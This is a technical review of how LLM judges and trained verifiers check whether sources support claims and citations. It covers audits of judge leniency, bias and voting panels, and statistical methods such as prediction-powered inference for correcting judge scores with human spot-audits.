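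VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's output, so it can reproduce VeriScore's mistakes, and agreement between the two does not measure accuracy. It also sometimes joins separate parts of a sentence into a causal claim that the answer never made. It is a good choice for comparing systems over many answers, but less suitable for deciding which sentence to correct.

GPT-4o, prompted with three examples, did far worse at the combined task. Its scores correlated at only 0.33 with VeriScore's, and it found no checkable claims in about 29% of the answers.

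### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge may need very little of the evidence, though putting all of it into one prompt is convenient. Kumar and colleagues first tested three judges on 1,100 LLM-AggreFact claims without the source, and balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%. With the source, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it was far less accurate without the source than the cheapest was with it.

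They then reduced the source for 166 answers to the three sentences nearest each claim, which made up 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. However, false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When they showed the judge only the other 89% of the source, false complaints nearly tripled.

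Searching a long document for relevant passages first is therefore reasonable. But checking against less text wrongly flags more claims as unsupported, so a claim that fails should be checked again against more of the source.

Irrelevant text did less harm than misleading text. With up to ten unrelated documents added to the true source, the share of errors found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source with the wrong document was worse than giving no source, raising false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

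Even a correct human-written summary made the judge less accurate when Kumar and colleagues placed it beside a news article. Balanced accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.8% because the judge rejected many more correct sentences. The researchers think the judge probably treated points missing from the summary as errors, although two good summaries of an article can include different details.

### Trained verifiers and prompted judges compared

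The best models of both kinds now have similar overall accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson list the LLM-AggreFact leaders as of 15 November 2026. Most are decision models, which answer questions, such as yes-or-no questions, with a probability instead of generating text. They resemble trained verifiers but also handle other kinds of question. The table adds two smaller systems from *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) and a prompted open model from *HalluGuard* (2025).

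| Model | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max, 27 billion parameters | Decision model | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4, 9 billion | Decision model | 77.8 |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion | Trained verifier | 78.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | Trained verifier | 77.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Prompted judge | 77.6 |
| Unnamed frontier model | Prompted judge | 79.6 (on a sample of 2,992 claims) |

Small gaps in this table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. GauntletScore scored 79.5 on the full benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.5 to 80.5. The benchmark's labels are also public, so any of the models may have seen them in training. Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck on examples from the benchmark's development set, which probably helped it on the test set.

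*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. There was no statistically clear difference in accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much. Using Jev first and sending only its less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra gave a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at $2.92 per thousand claims, compared with 73.8% at $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

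Models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, and GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern on their sample. One decision model accepted 89.5% of supported claims (its sensitivity) and rejected 67.8% of unsupported ones (its specificity), while both figures were close to 80% for the frontier model. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, the decision model would accept 32 of them and the frontier model about 20. But the frontier model would also wrongly reject about 183 supported claims, against 95 for the decision model. Because a decision model outputs probabilities, a user has some control over this balance and can raise the threshold for accepting a claim.

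Longer passages are harder for both kinds of model. The same decision model's balanced accuracy was 80.2% for sources under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more, although the two groups also contained different mixes of datasets. Kumar and colleagues found that, on one set of long-document summaries, giving a prompted judge the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%.

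Frontier judges may do better on long articles and multi-sentence summaries. On the CNN set, the leading decision models scored 63.9% to 67.8%, and the frontier model scored 75.0% on a sample. Checking one sentence at a time can narrow the gap. ContextCheck's balanced accuracy on these summaries rose from 64.3% to 69.0% when Yin and colleagues split them into sentences and combined the verdicts.

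Verifiers still do poorly on claims that combine facts from several places. On HoVer, a set of claims that draw on several Wikipedia articles, every trained verifier that Yin and colleagues tested scored below 56%, and GPT-4.1 scored 51.7%. ThinknCheck did much better on LLM-AggreFact when it wrote out its reasoning. It scored only 57.5% when Rao and colleagues trained it to give verdicts alone. MiniCheck and ContextCheck do well without written reasoning, so the benefit may be largest for very small models.

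Repeatability depends more on who controls the model than on whether it is trained or prompted. Anyone can download an open model, prompt it as a judge and keep its weights fixed, while a decision model on a company's servers can change or disappear. Hobbs and Hinson used date-stamped versions of hosted models but warn that an exact rerun may become impossible. They plan to train and host their own.

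Even with fixed weights, a model can give the same claim different verdicts if it chooses its words partly at random. Yin and colleagues turned this randomness off for ContextCheck, so it gives identical verdicts on repeated runs. Rao and colleagues left it on for ThinknCheck, so its verdicts could vary.

### When the texts change

A verifier with fixed weights can't change without its owner knowing, but it can become less accurate when it checks different kinds of text. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into claims that a verifier could check only by doing the arithmetic. MiniCheck was right on 51.3% of them and ThinknCheck on 52.2%, when guessing would give 50%. A new version of ThinknCheck, trained with extra scientific and arithmetic examples, reached 61.0%.

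Kumar and colleagues saw a similar failure with a checker built around a small trained entailment model. On answers that stayed close to their sources, the checker found 92.7% of the marked errors, slightly more than a prompted judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries, which paraphrase more, it rejected 92% of the correct ones.

Published results for MiniCheck on scientific claims conflict. On SciFact, which pairs claims with research abstracts, Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 50.0% for MiniCheck and 64.7% for ThinknCheck. Yin and colleagues report 89.3% for MiniCheck on an 89-claim version of SciFact. A model that gave every claim the same verdict would have a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, so MiniCheck's lower score may reflect a problem with the set-up.

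Some verifiers transfer well to new subjects. ContextCheck had a macro F1 of 91.4 on 629 medical examples despite having no training specific to medicine, while another verifier built on the same Llama model scored 51.8. Nobody could have predicted so large a difference from a benchmark average, so a team needs to test a verifier on labelled examples of its own texts, and test it again when the kind of answers being checked changes.

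## Which way judges err: two audits of cited answers

Judges with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, so a test against human labels needs to record the direction of the disagreements as well as their number. Two audits from 2026 give this breakdown for answers from research and search tools already in use.

### How ScholarQA-CS2 scores citations

ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, grades the long reports that AI research tools write in answer to computer science questions. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how well the benchmark's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agrees with experts.

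Two of the benchmark's four scores concern citations. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of a claim's citations that support it at least partially, averaged across claims. Suppose a report makes two claims. The first cites three papers, one that partially supports it and two that are irrelevant. The second cites one paper that fully supports it.

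Citation precision = (1/3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.67

Citation recall = (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5

A judge that mistakes partial support for full support will inflate recall but leave precision unchanged. The judge reads excerpts that the research tools supply as evidence. If a tool supplies only a paper's title, the judge can still give half credit, although a title is rarely enough to confirm a specific claim.

### Why preferences cannot test a support score

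Developers often validate such benchmarks by asking experts which of two reports they prefer, then checking whether the preferred report also has the higher score. Hwang and colleagues had five experts rank sets of three reports on 200 questions. Two experts ranked each set and agreed on only 55% of the pairs of reports. The benchmark's overall score matched an expert's preference on 51.6% of pairs, citation precision on 42.3% and citation recall on 41.9%.

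The last two figures are weak evidence of whether the judge's verdicts on support are right. An expert may prefer a badly cited report because it covers more of the topic, and the citation scores would then not match the expert's preference even if every verdict was right. When the experts also rated each quality separately, some experts' preferences closely followed their own citation ratings, while others cared more about relevance or coverage.

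Having the experts rate citations directly helped only in part. They chose five to eight central claims in each report and assessed the support for each claim. On questions close to the experts' fields, their agreement with the judge about which report had better citation recall was 63.3%, compared with 43.3% when the researchers used overall preferences. Agreement about citation precision fell slightly, from 53.3% to 50.0%. One problem was that the experts and the judge had often assessed different claims.

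### Eighty claims, one at a time

To remove that mismatch, Hwang and colleagues asked 15 researchers in AI and language processing to check 80 claims against their cited excerpts. The researchers could mark a claim "fully supported" only if the sources supported every aspect of it. They agreed with the judge on 69% of verdicts about full support and on 75% of verdicts about whether a single citation supported its claim. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected.

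By the researchers' standard, the judge wrongly accepted about 26% of the claims and wrongly rejected about 5%, so its citation recall would be roughly 22 percentage points too high. This imbalance matters more for the total than the 69% agreement rate does. The sample is small, and the 69% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, but an imbalance this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

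Claims from one research tool, Elicit, often confused the researchers. Without those claims, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that unclear claims caused much of the disagreement. That is plausible, and their own reformatting of the reports may have made Elicit's harder to follow. But a judge also errs when it accepts a claim that a specialist can't interpret. Asking raters first whether they understand the claim, as Rashkin and colleagues did, would separate confusion from lack of support.

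The annotators' expertise may also affect the result. In another experiment, experts wrote questions about topics they knew intimately and assessed the reports that answered them. Their agreement with the judge on citation recall was 53.3%, ten points lower than for questions merely close to their fields. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature well expect more evidence for a claim. But the difference could easily be chance, since it is based on 60 pairs of reports in one setting and 75 in the other, with different questions.

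If the explanation is right, the specialists may have been applying a different standard rather than the same one more accurately. Someone who knows the literature can see that a claim needs three more papers, but under the rubric annotators judge only whether the cited ones support it. Specialist knowledge still helps annotators understand technical passages, and it may make them less willing to defer to the judge. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts where they disagreed with the judge about relevance, the experts switched to its answer more often on topics they knew less well.

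### Claims that cite videos

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, studied answers in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cites YouTube videos. They asked the model 2,109 medical, economic and general questions and collected 11,943 claims, each citing one video. Three judges compared every claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The judges could use the rest of the answer only to work out what words such as "it" referred to.

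The rubric has one verdict for supported claims and six for different failures. The judges mostly used three of the six: "contradicted", "overstated" (for example, changing "some" to "all") and "unverifiable" (for specific details that the source does not contain).

The judges read only text, so they could wrongly reject a claim about something visible on screen. In a separate test on 997 claims, half of them previously rejected, Gemini 3 Flash received the video as well as the text and accepted 62.6%. If it accepted all the previously accepted claims, it also accepted about a quarter of the rejected ones. The rates below therefore measure support in the text only, and the video may show evidence for some of the claims counted as unsupported.

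To check the judges, two people first labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them. They then labelled different claims, which brought Annotator 1's sample to 102, including the shared 49, while Annotator 2 labelled 101 others. Both samples contained roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected, so the agreement rates would not hold for an ordinary mix of claims. In the table, a miss is an unsupported claim that the judge accepted, and a false alarm is a supported claim that it rejected.

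| Judge | Annotator 1: agreement | Misses | False alarms | Annotator 2: agreement | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | Not reported | Not reported | 95.0% | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 6 | 12 | 94.1% | 1 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80.4% | 14 | 6 | 90.1% | 7 | 3 |

Grok had more than twice as many misses as false alarms in both samples, while GPT-5.2 had the opposite pattern. The two agreed with Annotator 1 at similar rates (82.4% for GPT-5.2 and 80.4% for Grok), so agreement alone doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was strict and Grok was lenient.

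The comparison favours Gemini 3 Flash, because its verdicts determined which claims the annotators saw. It rejected 3.8% to 6.0% of claims in the full set, depending on the subject, yet these rejected claims made up half of each sample. The samples would rarely have included claims that Gemini wrongly accepted and Grok rightly rejected. Grok's rejection rates in the full set were almost the same (3.7% to 6.5%), so it must have rejected other claims that Gemini accepted. The audit can't show how many of those rejections were right.

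GPT-5.2 rejected far more claims than the other two judges. For the general questions, the reported rate of unsupported claims is 6.0% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, 6.5% with Grok and 18.7% with GPT-5.2. Most of the gap comes from claims judged overstated, which made up 60.3% of GPT-5.2's rejections. Without the overstated claims, the three rates would be 5.6%, 5.7% and 7.4%, so the judges found similar numbers of contradictions and missing details but had very different thresholds for exaggeration.

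Whether 6% or 19% is closer to the truth therefore depends on how much exaggeration a reader will tolerate. The human labels can't settle this, partly because the samples were balanced by Gemini's verdicts and so would have included few of the claims that only GPT-5.2 rejected. A better sample would include extra claims on which the judges disagree.

### Why judges accept too much

A model can mistake a passage on the right topic for support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this with citations from American court opinions and legal briefs. The study changed some citations to a different case and others to a different page of the same case, then gave fourteen model configurations the newly cited text. They caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Their explanations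 show that they often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the same legal topic.

Some of the altered citations may still have been valid, since a neighbouring page can contain the same information. Three legal analysts checked a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so mislabelling is unlikely to explain most of the misses.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* found that shared vocabulary is a poor guide to whether evidence supports a claim. For claims about research abstracts, word overlap averaged 0.064 with supporting evidence and 0.055 with contradicting evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. This complicates Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's finding, in the video audit, that judges were less likely to reject claims that shared more nouns with the source. Faithful claims may well reuse the source's words, but judges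 that treat shared words as support would produce the same pattern.

Judges' outside knowledge is another likely cause. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen judges grade answers against a supplied reference answer, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the references were random wrong answers. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the reference because the reference contradicted their outside knowledge. When the wrong references instead matched errors in a judge's own knowledge, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.

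In that experiment, outside knowledge mostly made judges too strict. With cited answers, it could easily make them too lenient if they accept claims they recognise as true without finding the evidence. Newer models may have less of this problem, since GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same science questions.

Judges can also overlook the end of a sentence, as GPT-4o sometimes did at TREC. In the video audit, one transcript described nail changes that become less frequent with each finger after the thumb. The claim repeated most of this but ended by saying that the changes become less severe. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 rejected it, but Grok accepted it. These are individual examples, so it is unclear how much this kind of error contributes to leniency overall. A simple test would be to put the same unsupported detail at the beginning of some claims and the end of others.

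The rubric's rules for borderline cases can also push verdicts in one direction. Under the video audit's prompt, judges had to accept a claim that "accurately summarizes the specific topic, action, or prediction of the video", so they may have excused small errors. By contrast, *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* describes a two-verdict prompt that required judges to reject a claim if any important part was missing or too broad. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, the tie-break rule favoured the less generous verdict, and the judge was slightly strict. But all three judges in the video audit had the same prompt, so its rules can't explain why GPT-5.2 rejected about three times as many general claims as the others.

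A judge of support can also be too strict. *GANDR* (2026) describes a checker for legal answers and compares it with two law-trained annotators, who labelled 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. The checker flagged 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were right. Those figures imply that it was slightly strict, flagging about 9% more claims than the annotators did.

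A judge may also be lenient about one quality and not another. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about policy, GPT-5.4 scored answers from 0 to 2. Its average score was 0.035 above the human average for support from the retrieved text and 0.202 above for correctness. On support, it agreed moderately with humans about individual answers (kappa 0.40), so some errors probably cancelled out in the average.

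### Feedback on student code

The most lenient judging was in a different task, assessing feedback on code. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of the comments invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

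High overall accuracy can hide this. Out of 1,000 comments, 75 would be invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would accept 56 of those and reject 37 valid ones, for an accuracy of about 91%. Accepting every comment would give 92.5%.

Jain and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other tasks. To judge a comment on code, a model has to work out what the program does and what the student intended, whereas a judge of support is given the evidence. In the video audit, even Grok rejected 39 of the 46 claims (85%) that Annotator 2 labeled unsupported. The Singapore figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a citation judge misses errors. They do show that leniency can affect models from several companies at once, so a second judge may not catch what the first one missed.

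### Stricter rubrics

A stricter prompt catches more errors, but it also rejects more sound claims. When Verma told models to check that the cited page itself supported the claim, the share of wrong-page citations in court opinions that they caught rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more valid citations.

The same trade-off appears between models using the original prompt. The last two columns of the table apply their error rates to 1,000 citations, 100 of which point to the wrong page.

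| Judge | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Errors caught per 1,000 citations | False alarms per 1,000 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 61 | 314 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 59 | 107 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 37 | 37 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash catch nearly the same number of errors, but GPT-4o raises three times as many false alarms. Changing the model can therefore improve the checking overall, while a stricter prompt may catch more errors only by raising more false alarms.

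Lee and colleagues also tried to stop judges from relying on outside knowledge by prompting them with detailed instructions, worked examples and written reasoning, but none of these solved the problem. Making the judge check each part of a claim separately may help it catch details it would otherwise overlook. *SEVA* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a study had "500 participants from 12 countries", when the source has 500 volunteers from 8. Its verifier finds that the number of people matches but the number of countries doesn't, so it rejects the claim.

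### Panels of judges

A panel's result depends heavily on how the judges' votes are combined. In the video audit, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok agreed on more than 96% of claims, so GPT-5.2 could decide a majority vote on fewer than 4%. A majority vote would therefore give rejection rates close to those of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok, which were lower than GPT-5.2's. If one judge's objection were enough to reject a claim, the rejection rate for general questions would be at least 18.7%.

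Judges can also agree on most items but differ widely in how often they find contradictions. *Privacy Washing* (2026) used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to look for contradictions in privacy policies. The judges were unanimous on 83.6% of items in one dataset, mainly because contradictions were rare. The OpenAI judge found contradictions in 16.4% of the items, and the Google judge in 6.5%. The paper also warns that the judges may share biases.

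Jain and colleagues tested both ways of voting on the code feedback. A majority of the 14 judges rejected 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment if at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid comments. All 14 judges accepted the same invalid comments in about a quarter of cases, so no voting rule could have rejected those.

The researchers also needed human labels to set the threshold at four. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's summary, recommends treating an output as suspect when a few judges flag it.

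### Judges from another family

Using a different company's model as the judge guards against self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using yes-or-no criteria that code could check, such as whether a text contains commas. Looking only at criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

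On code tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, although it made few errors overall. On instruction-following, most judges showed a small preference for their own answers, but the preference was statistically clear for only two of the twelve. A panel of five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce a judge's bias towards its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing the model slightly reduced the bias, by about 8%. Judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own.

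These experiments did not measure whether a source supports a claim, and self-preference seems to explain little of the leniency in the video audit. Gemini 3 Flash was judging claims by another Gemini model, but Annotator 2 found no unsupported claims among those Gemini 3 Flash had accepted. A proper test for family preference would also have needed claims written by models from other companies.

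Hwang and colleagues reran their benchmark with judges from Anthropic and OpenAI and got similar results, but they compared these judges only with experts' overall preferences. That comparison cannot show whether another judge would have been less lenient about citations. In the video audit, Grok judged a model from a different company and still accepted 21 claims that the annotators found unsupported.

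## Turning a human spot-audit into a corrected score

When people check a sample of a judge's verdicts, they can use the errors they find to correct the judge's overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their paper is about answers judged correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for claims judged supported or unsupported.

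### From the raw rate to the true rate

The raw rate is the share of claims that the judge accepts. The true rate is the share that careful human raters would find supported, whether or not those claims are true in the world. The judge accepts most of the supported claims and, by mistake, some of the unsupported ones:

Raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the sources support 90% of the claims. It accepts 81% of all claims correctly (0.9 × 0.9) and another 3% wrongly (0.3 × 0.1), so its raw rate is 84%. Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

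True rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

True rate = (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90

The size and direction of the judge's error depend on the answers it is checking:

| True rate | Raw rate from this judge | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 70% | 72% | +2 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

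When the true rate is 75%, the judge wrongly rejects 7.5% of all claims and wrongly accepts another 7.5%, so the errors cancel. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. The raw rate also understates differences between systems, because a 10-point improvement in the true rate raises it by only 6 points.

### Uncertainty in the correction

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. An honest interval has to include that uncertainty as well as the uncertainty in the raw rate. If t is the true rate, r the raw rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is:

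[r(1 − r)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of claims the judge labelled, while m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the audit. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

If the judge above labels 1,000 claims and the audit contains 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones, the corrected rate is 90%, give or take about 10 points. The ordinary margin around the raw rate would be only 2.3 points, giving an interval of roughly 82% to 86% that misses the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, except where the judge's errors happened to cancel. Their own intervals contained it about 95% of the time. (They also add an imaginary success and failure to each audit group, which makes the method more reliable in small samples.)

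Having the judge label more claims would hardly narrow the margin of error. Even with unlimited labels from the judge, the margin would be about 9 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audit.

Dividing the human labels better helps a little more. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best ratio:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − c)/(1 − s)]

For this judge the ratio is about 0.33, so 200 labels should cover about 150 supported claims and 50 unsupported ones, which cuts the margin to 8.4 points. Supported claims get more labels because they are so numerous that a small error in the sensitivity changes the total a lot. Lee and colleagues suggest first running a pilot of, for example, ten claims of each kind to get rough values for the formula.

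Auditors don't know which claims are unsupported until they read them. If one claim in ten is unsupported, they would have to read about 500 to find 50. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that their calculations of the best split leave out this extra reading. The judge has already given a verdict on every claim, so it is easier to sample by verdict.

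### A worked audit

In this invented example, a judge labels 10,000 claims and accepts 84% of them. Human raters then check 100 randomly chosen accepted claims and 100 randomly chosen rejected ones.

| | Audited | Humans find supported | Humans find unsupported | Claims in the full set | Weight of each audited claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 100 | 90 | 10 | 8,400 | 84 |
| Judge rejects | 100 | 30 | 70 | 1,600 | 16 |

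Each audited claim has to stand for all the others with the same verdict. An accepted claim therefore represents 84 claims and a rejected one represents 16:

Supported claims = 90 × 84 + 30 × 16 = 7,560 + 480 = 8,040

The corrected rate is 80.4%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from the two groups, each weighted by its share of the full set:

√(0.84² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.16² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.026

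This gives a 95% interval of 75.3% to 85.5% (±5.1 points). The interval includes the judge's raw score of 84%, so the audit suggests that the judge is lenient but doesn't establish it.

The other measures change a lot when the same weights are applied:

| Measure | Unweighted, 200 audited claims | Weighted to all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 60% | 80.4% |
| Agreement | 80% | 86.8% |
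| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 94.0% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 57.1% |

The unweighted column describes the audit sample, where rejected claims make up half the total instead of 16%. Putting the unweighted sensitivity and specificity into the correction formula gives an impossible true rate of 114%. The weighted values give 80.4% again.

The weighted agreement of 86.8% looks good, but a judge that accepted every claim would score 80.4%. For kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 0.84 × 0.804 + 0.16 × 0.196, or about 0.707:

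κ = (0.868 − 0.707) / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 0.55

The judge wrongly accepts about 840 of the 10,000 claims and wrongly rejects about 480, but neither agreement, kappa nor the corrected rate shows these counts.

The specificity is the most worrying figure, because the judge catches only 57% of unsupported claims. It is also the least certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 72%, because the estimate of 840 missed claims rests on the ten that raters found. If they had found five unsupported claims among the accepted ones, the specificity estimate would have been 73%.

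Checking only the claims that the judge rejects would be worse than having a small sample. Auditors may be tempted to do this because someone has to look at those claims anyway. In this example, they would find the 480 wrongly rejected claims but none of the 840 wrongly accepted ones, and would mistakenly raise the score from 84% to 88.8%.

### Why agreement and consistency are not enough

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it also depends on the share of claims that the sources support. If the sources supported 95% of claims and the judge in the worked audit kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its agreement would rise to 92% while its kappa would fall to 0.38. So you can't directly compare kappas from different sets of answers.

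Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percent agreement with kappa for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where a judge chooses the better of two answers, agreement with human experts was 79% to 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their agreement figures exclude human ties, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

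The study's finding about repeatability is more convincing. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, so it gave almost the same verdicts each time. But it favoured answers in one position about 69% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders, and its kappa on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, was only 0.29. A support judge doesn't choose between positions, but it could also be perfectly repeatable without being accurate, for example by accepting every claim.

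Good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but ranked 20th of the 21 judges on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks of different kinds, though a team's own labelled claims are a better test.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) show in *Judge's Verdict* that correlation with human scores is not enough. As with the system rankings at TREC, a judge can correlate strongly with people even if all its scores are too high or too low. In the study, 54 models compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, a task close to support checking, and three people scored every answer. Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with the individual raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other, or more closely. GPT-4o passed the correlation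 test at 0.818, but its kappa with the raters was 0.728, compared with an average of 0.801 between raters.

Four judges agreed with the raters unusually well, with kappas of up to 0.813. Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and suggest that they may either avoid individual raters' mistakes or follow the majority view and miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ. The cut-off for this label depends on how much kappa varied among just three pairs of raters, and none of the four judges would meet a slightly stricter one.

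### Prediction-powered inference

Reweighting by verdict is a special case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many cheap predictions with a few human labels. The simplest version starts with the judge's average over all claims, then subtracts the average error found in a random audit. Suppose the judge accepts 84% of all claims. In the audit it accepts 86%, while the raters accept 82%:

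Corrected rate = 84% − (86% − 82%) = 80%

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count. It starts with the human average in the audit and adds part of the difference between the judge's average over all claims and its average in the audit:

Corrected rate = 82% + λ × (84% − 86%)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge and gives 82%, while setting it to 1 gives the same result as the simple version. When there are many more judged claims than audited ones, the best value is close to the share of accepted claims that raters find supported minus the share of rejected claims that they find supported. In the worked audit those shares were 90% and 30%, so λ would be 0.6 and the corrected rate would be 80.8%.

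Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, the best-tuned PPI++ is as precise in large samples as reweighting by verdict. Both are more precise, sometimes much more, than the formula using sensitivity and specificity. The table uses the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and assumes a true rate of 90%, an unlimited number of judged claims and 200 human labels chosen at random.

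| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Average the human labels and ignore the judge | ±4.2 points |
| Correct with sensitivity and specificity | ±7.4 points |
| Reweight by verdict, or use the best-tuned PPI++ | ±3.6 points |

The sensitivity and specificity formula does worse here than using no judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help on another benchmark. Choi and colleagues calculated that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the formula would save human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of answering model and judge. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting for its errors would take four times as many human labels as estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy directly.

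Chen and colleagues tested the methods on real human preferences, with labels for only about 40 to 50 comparisons at a time. The sensitivity and specificity formula gave almost useless 90% intervals, 76 to 96 percentage points wide. PPI++ and reweighting gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide.

Prediction-powered inference also works for scores with more than two levels. If partial support earns half a point, an auditor can sample claims from each verdict, average the human scores within each verdict, and weight those averages by how often the judge gives each one. The other formula needs a separate error rate for every combination of human label and judge verdict, so rare verdicts require many more labels. In a simulation with six ratings, Lee and colleagues used it to correct a judge that chose the middle ratings too often. The corrected totals were closer to the truth on average but varied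 more from run to run.

### When an audit can be reused

The one advantage of the sensitivity and specificity formula is that it can stay accurate when a team applies an old audit to new answers. Suppose the judge from the worked audit keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, but a new system produces answers in which only 50% of claims are supported. The judge would accept about 68% of them. The old weights count 90% of accepted claims and 30% of rejected ones as supported, so they would give a corrected rate of 71%. The sensitivity and specificity formula would give the correct rate of 50%.

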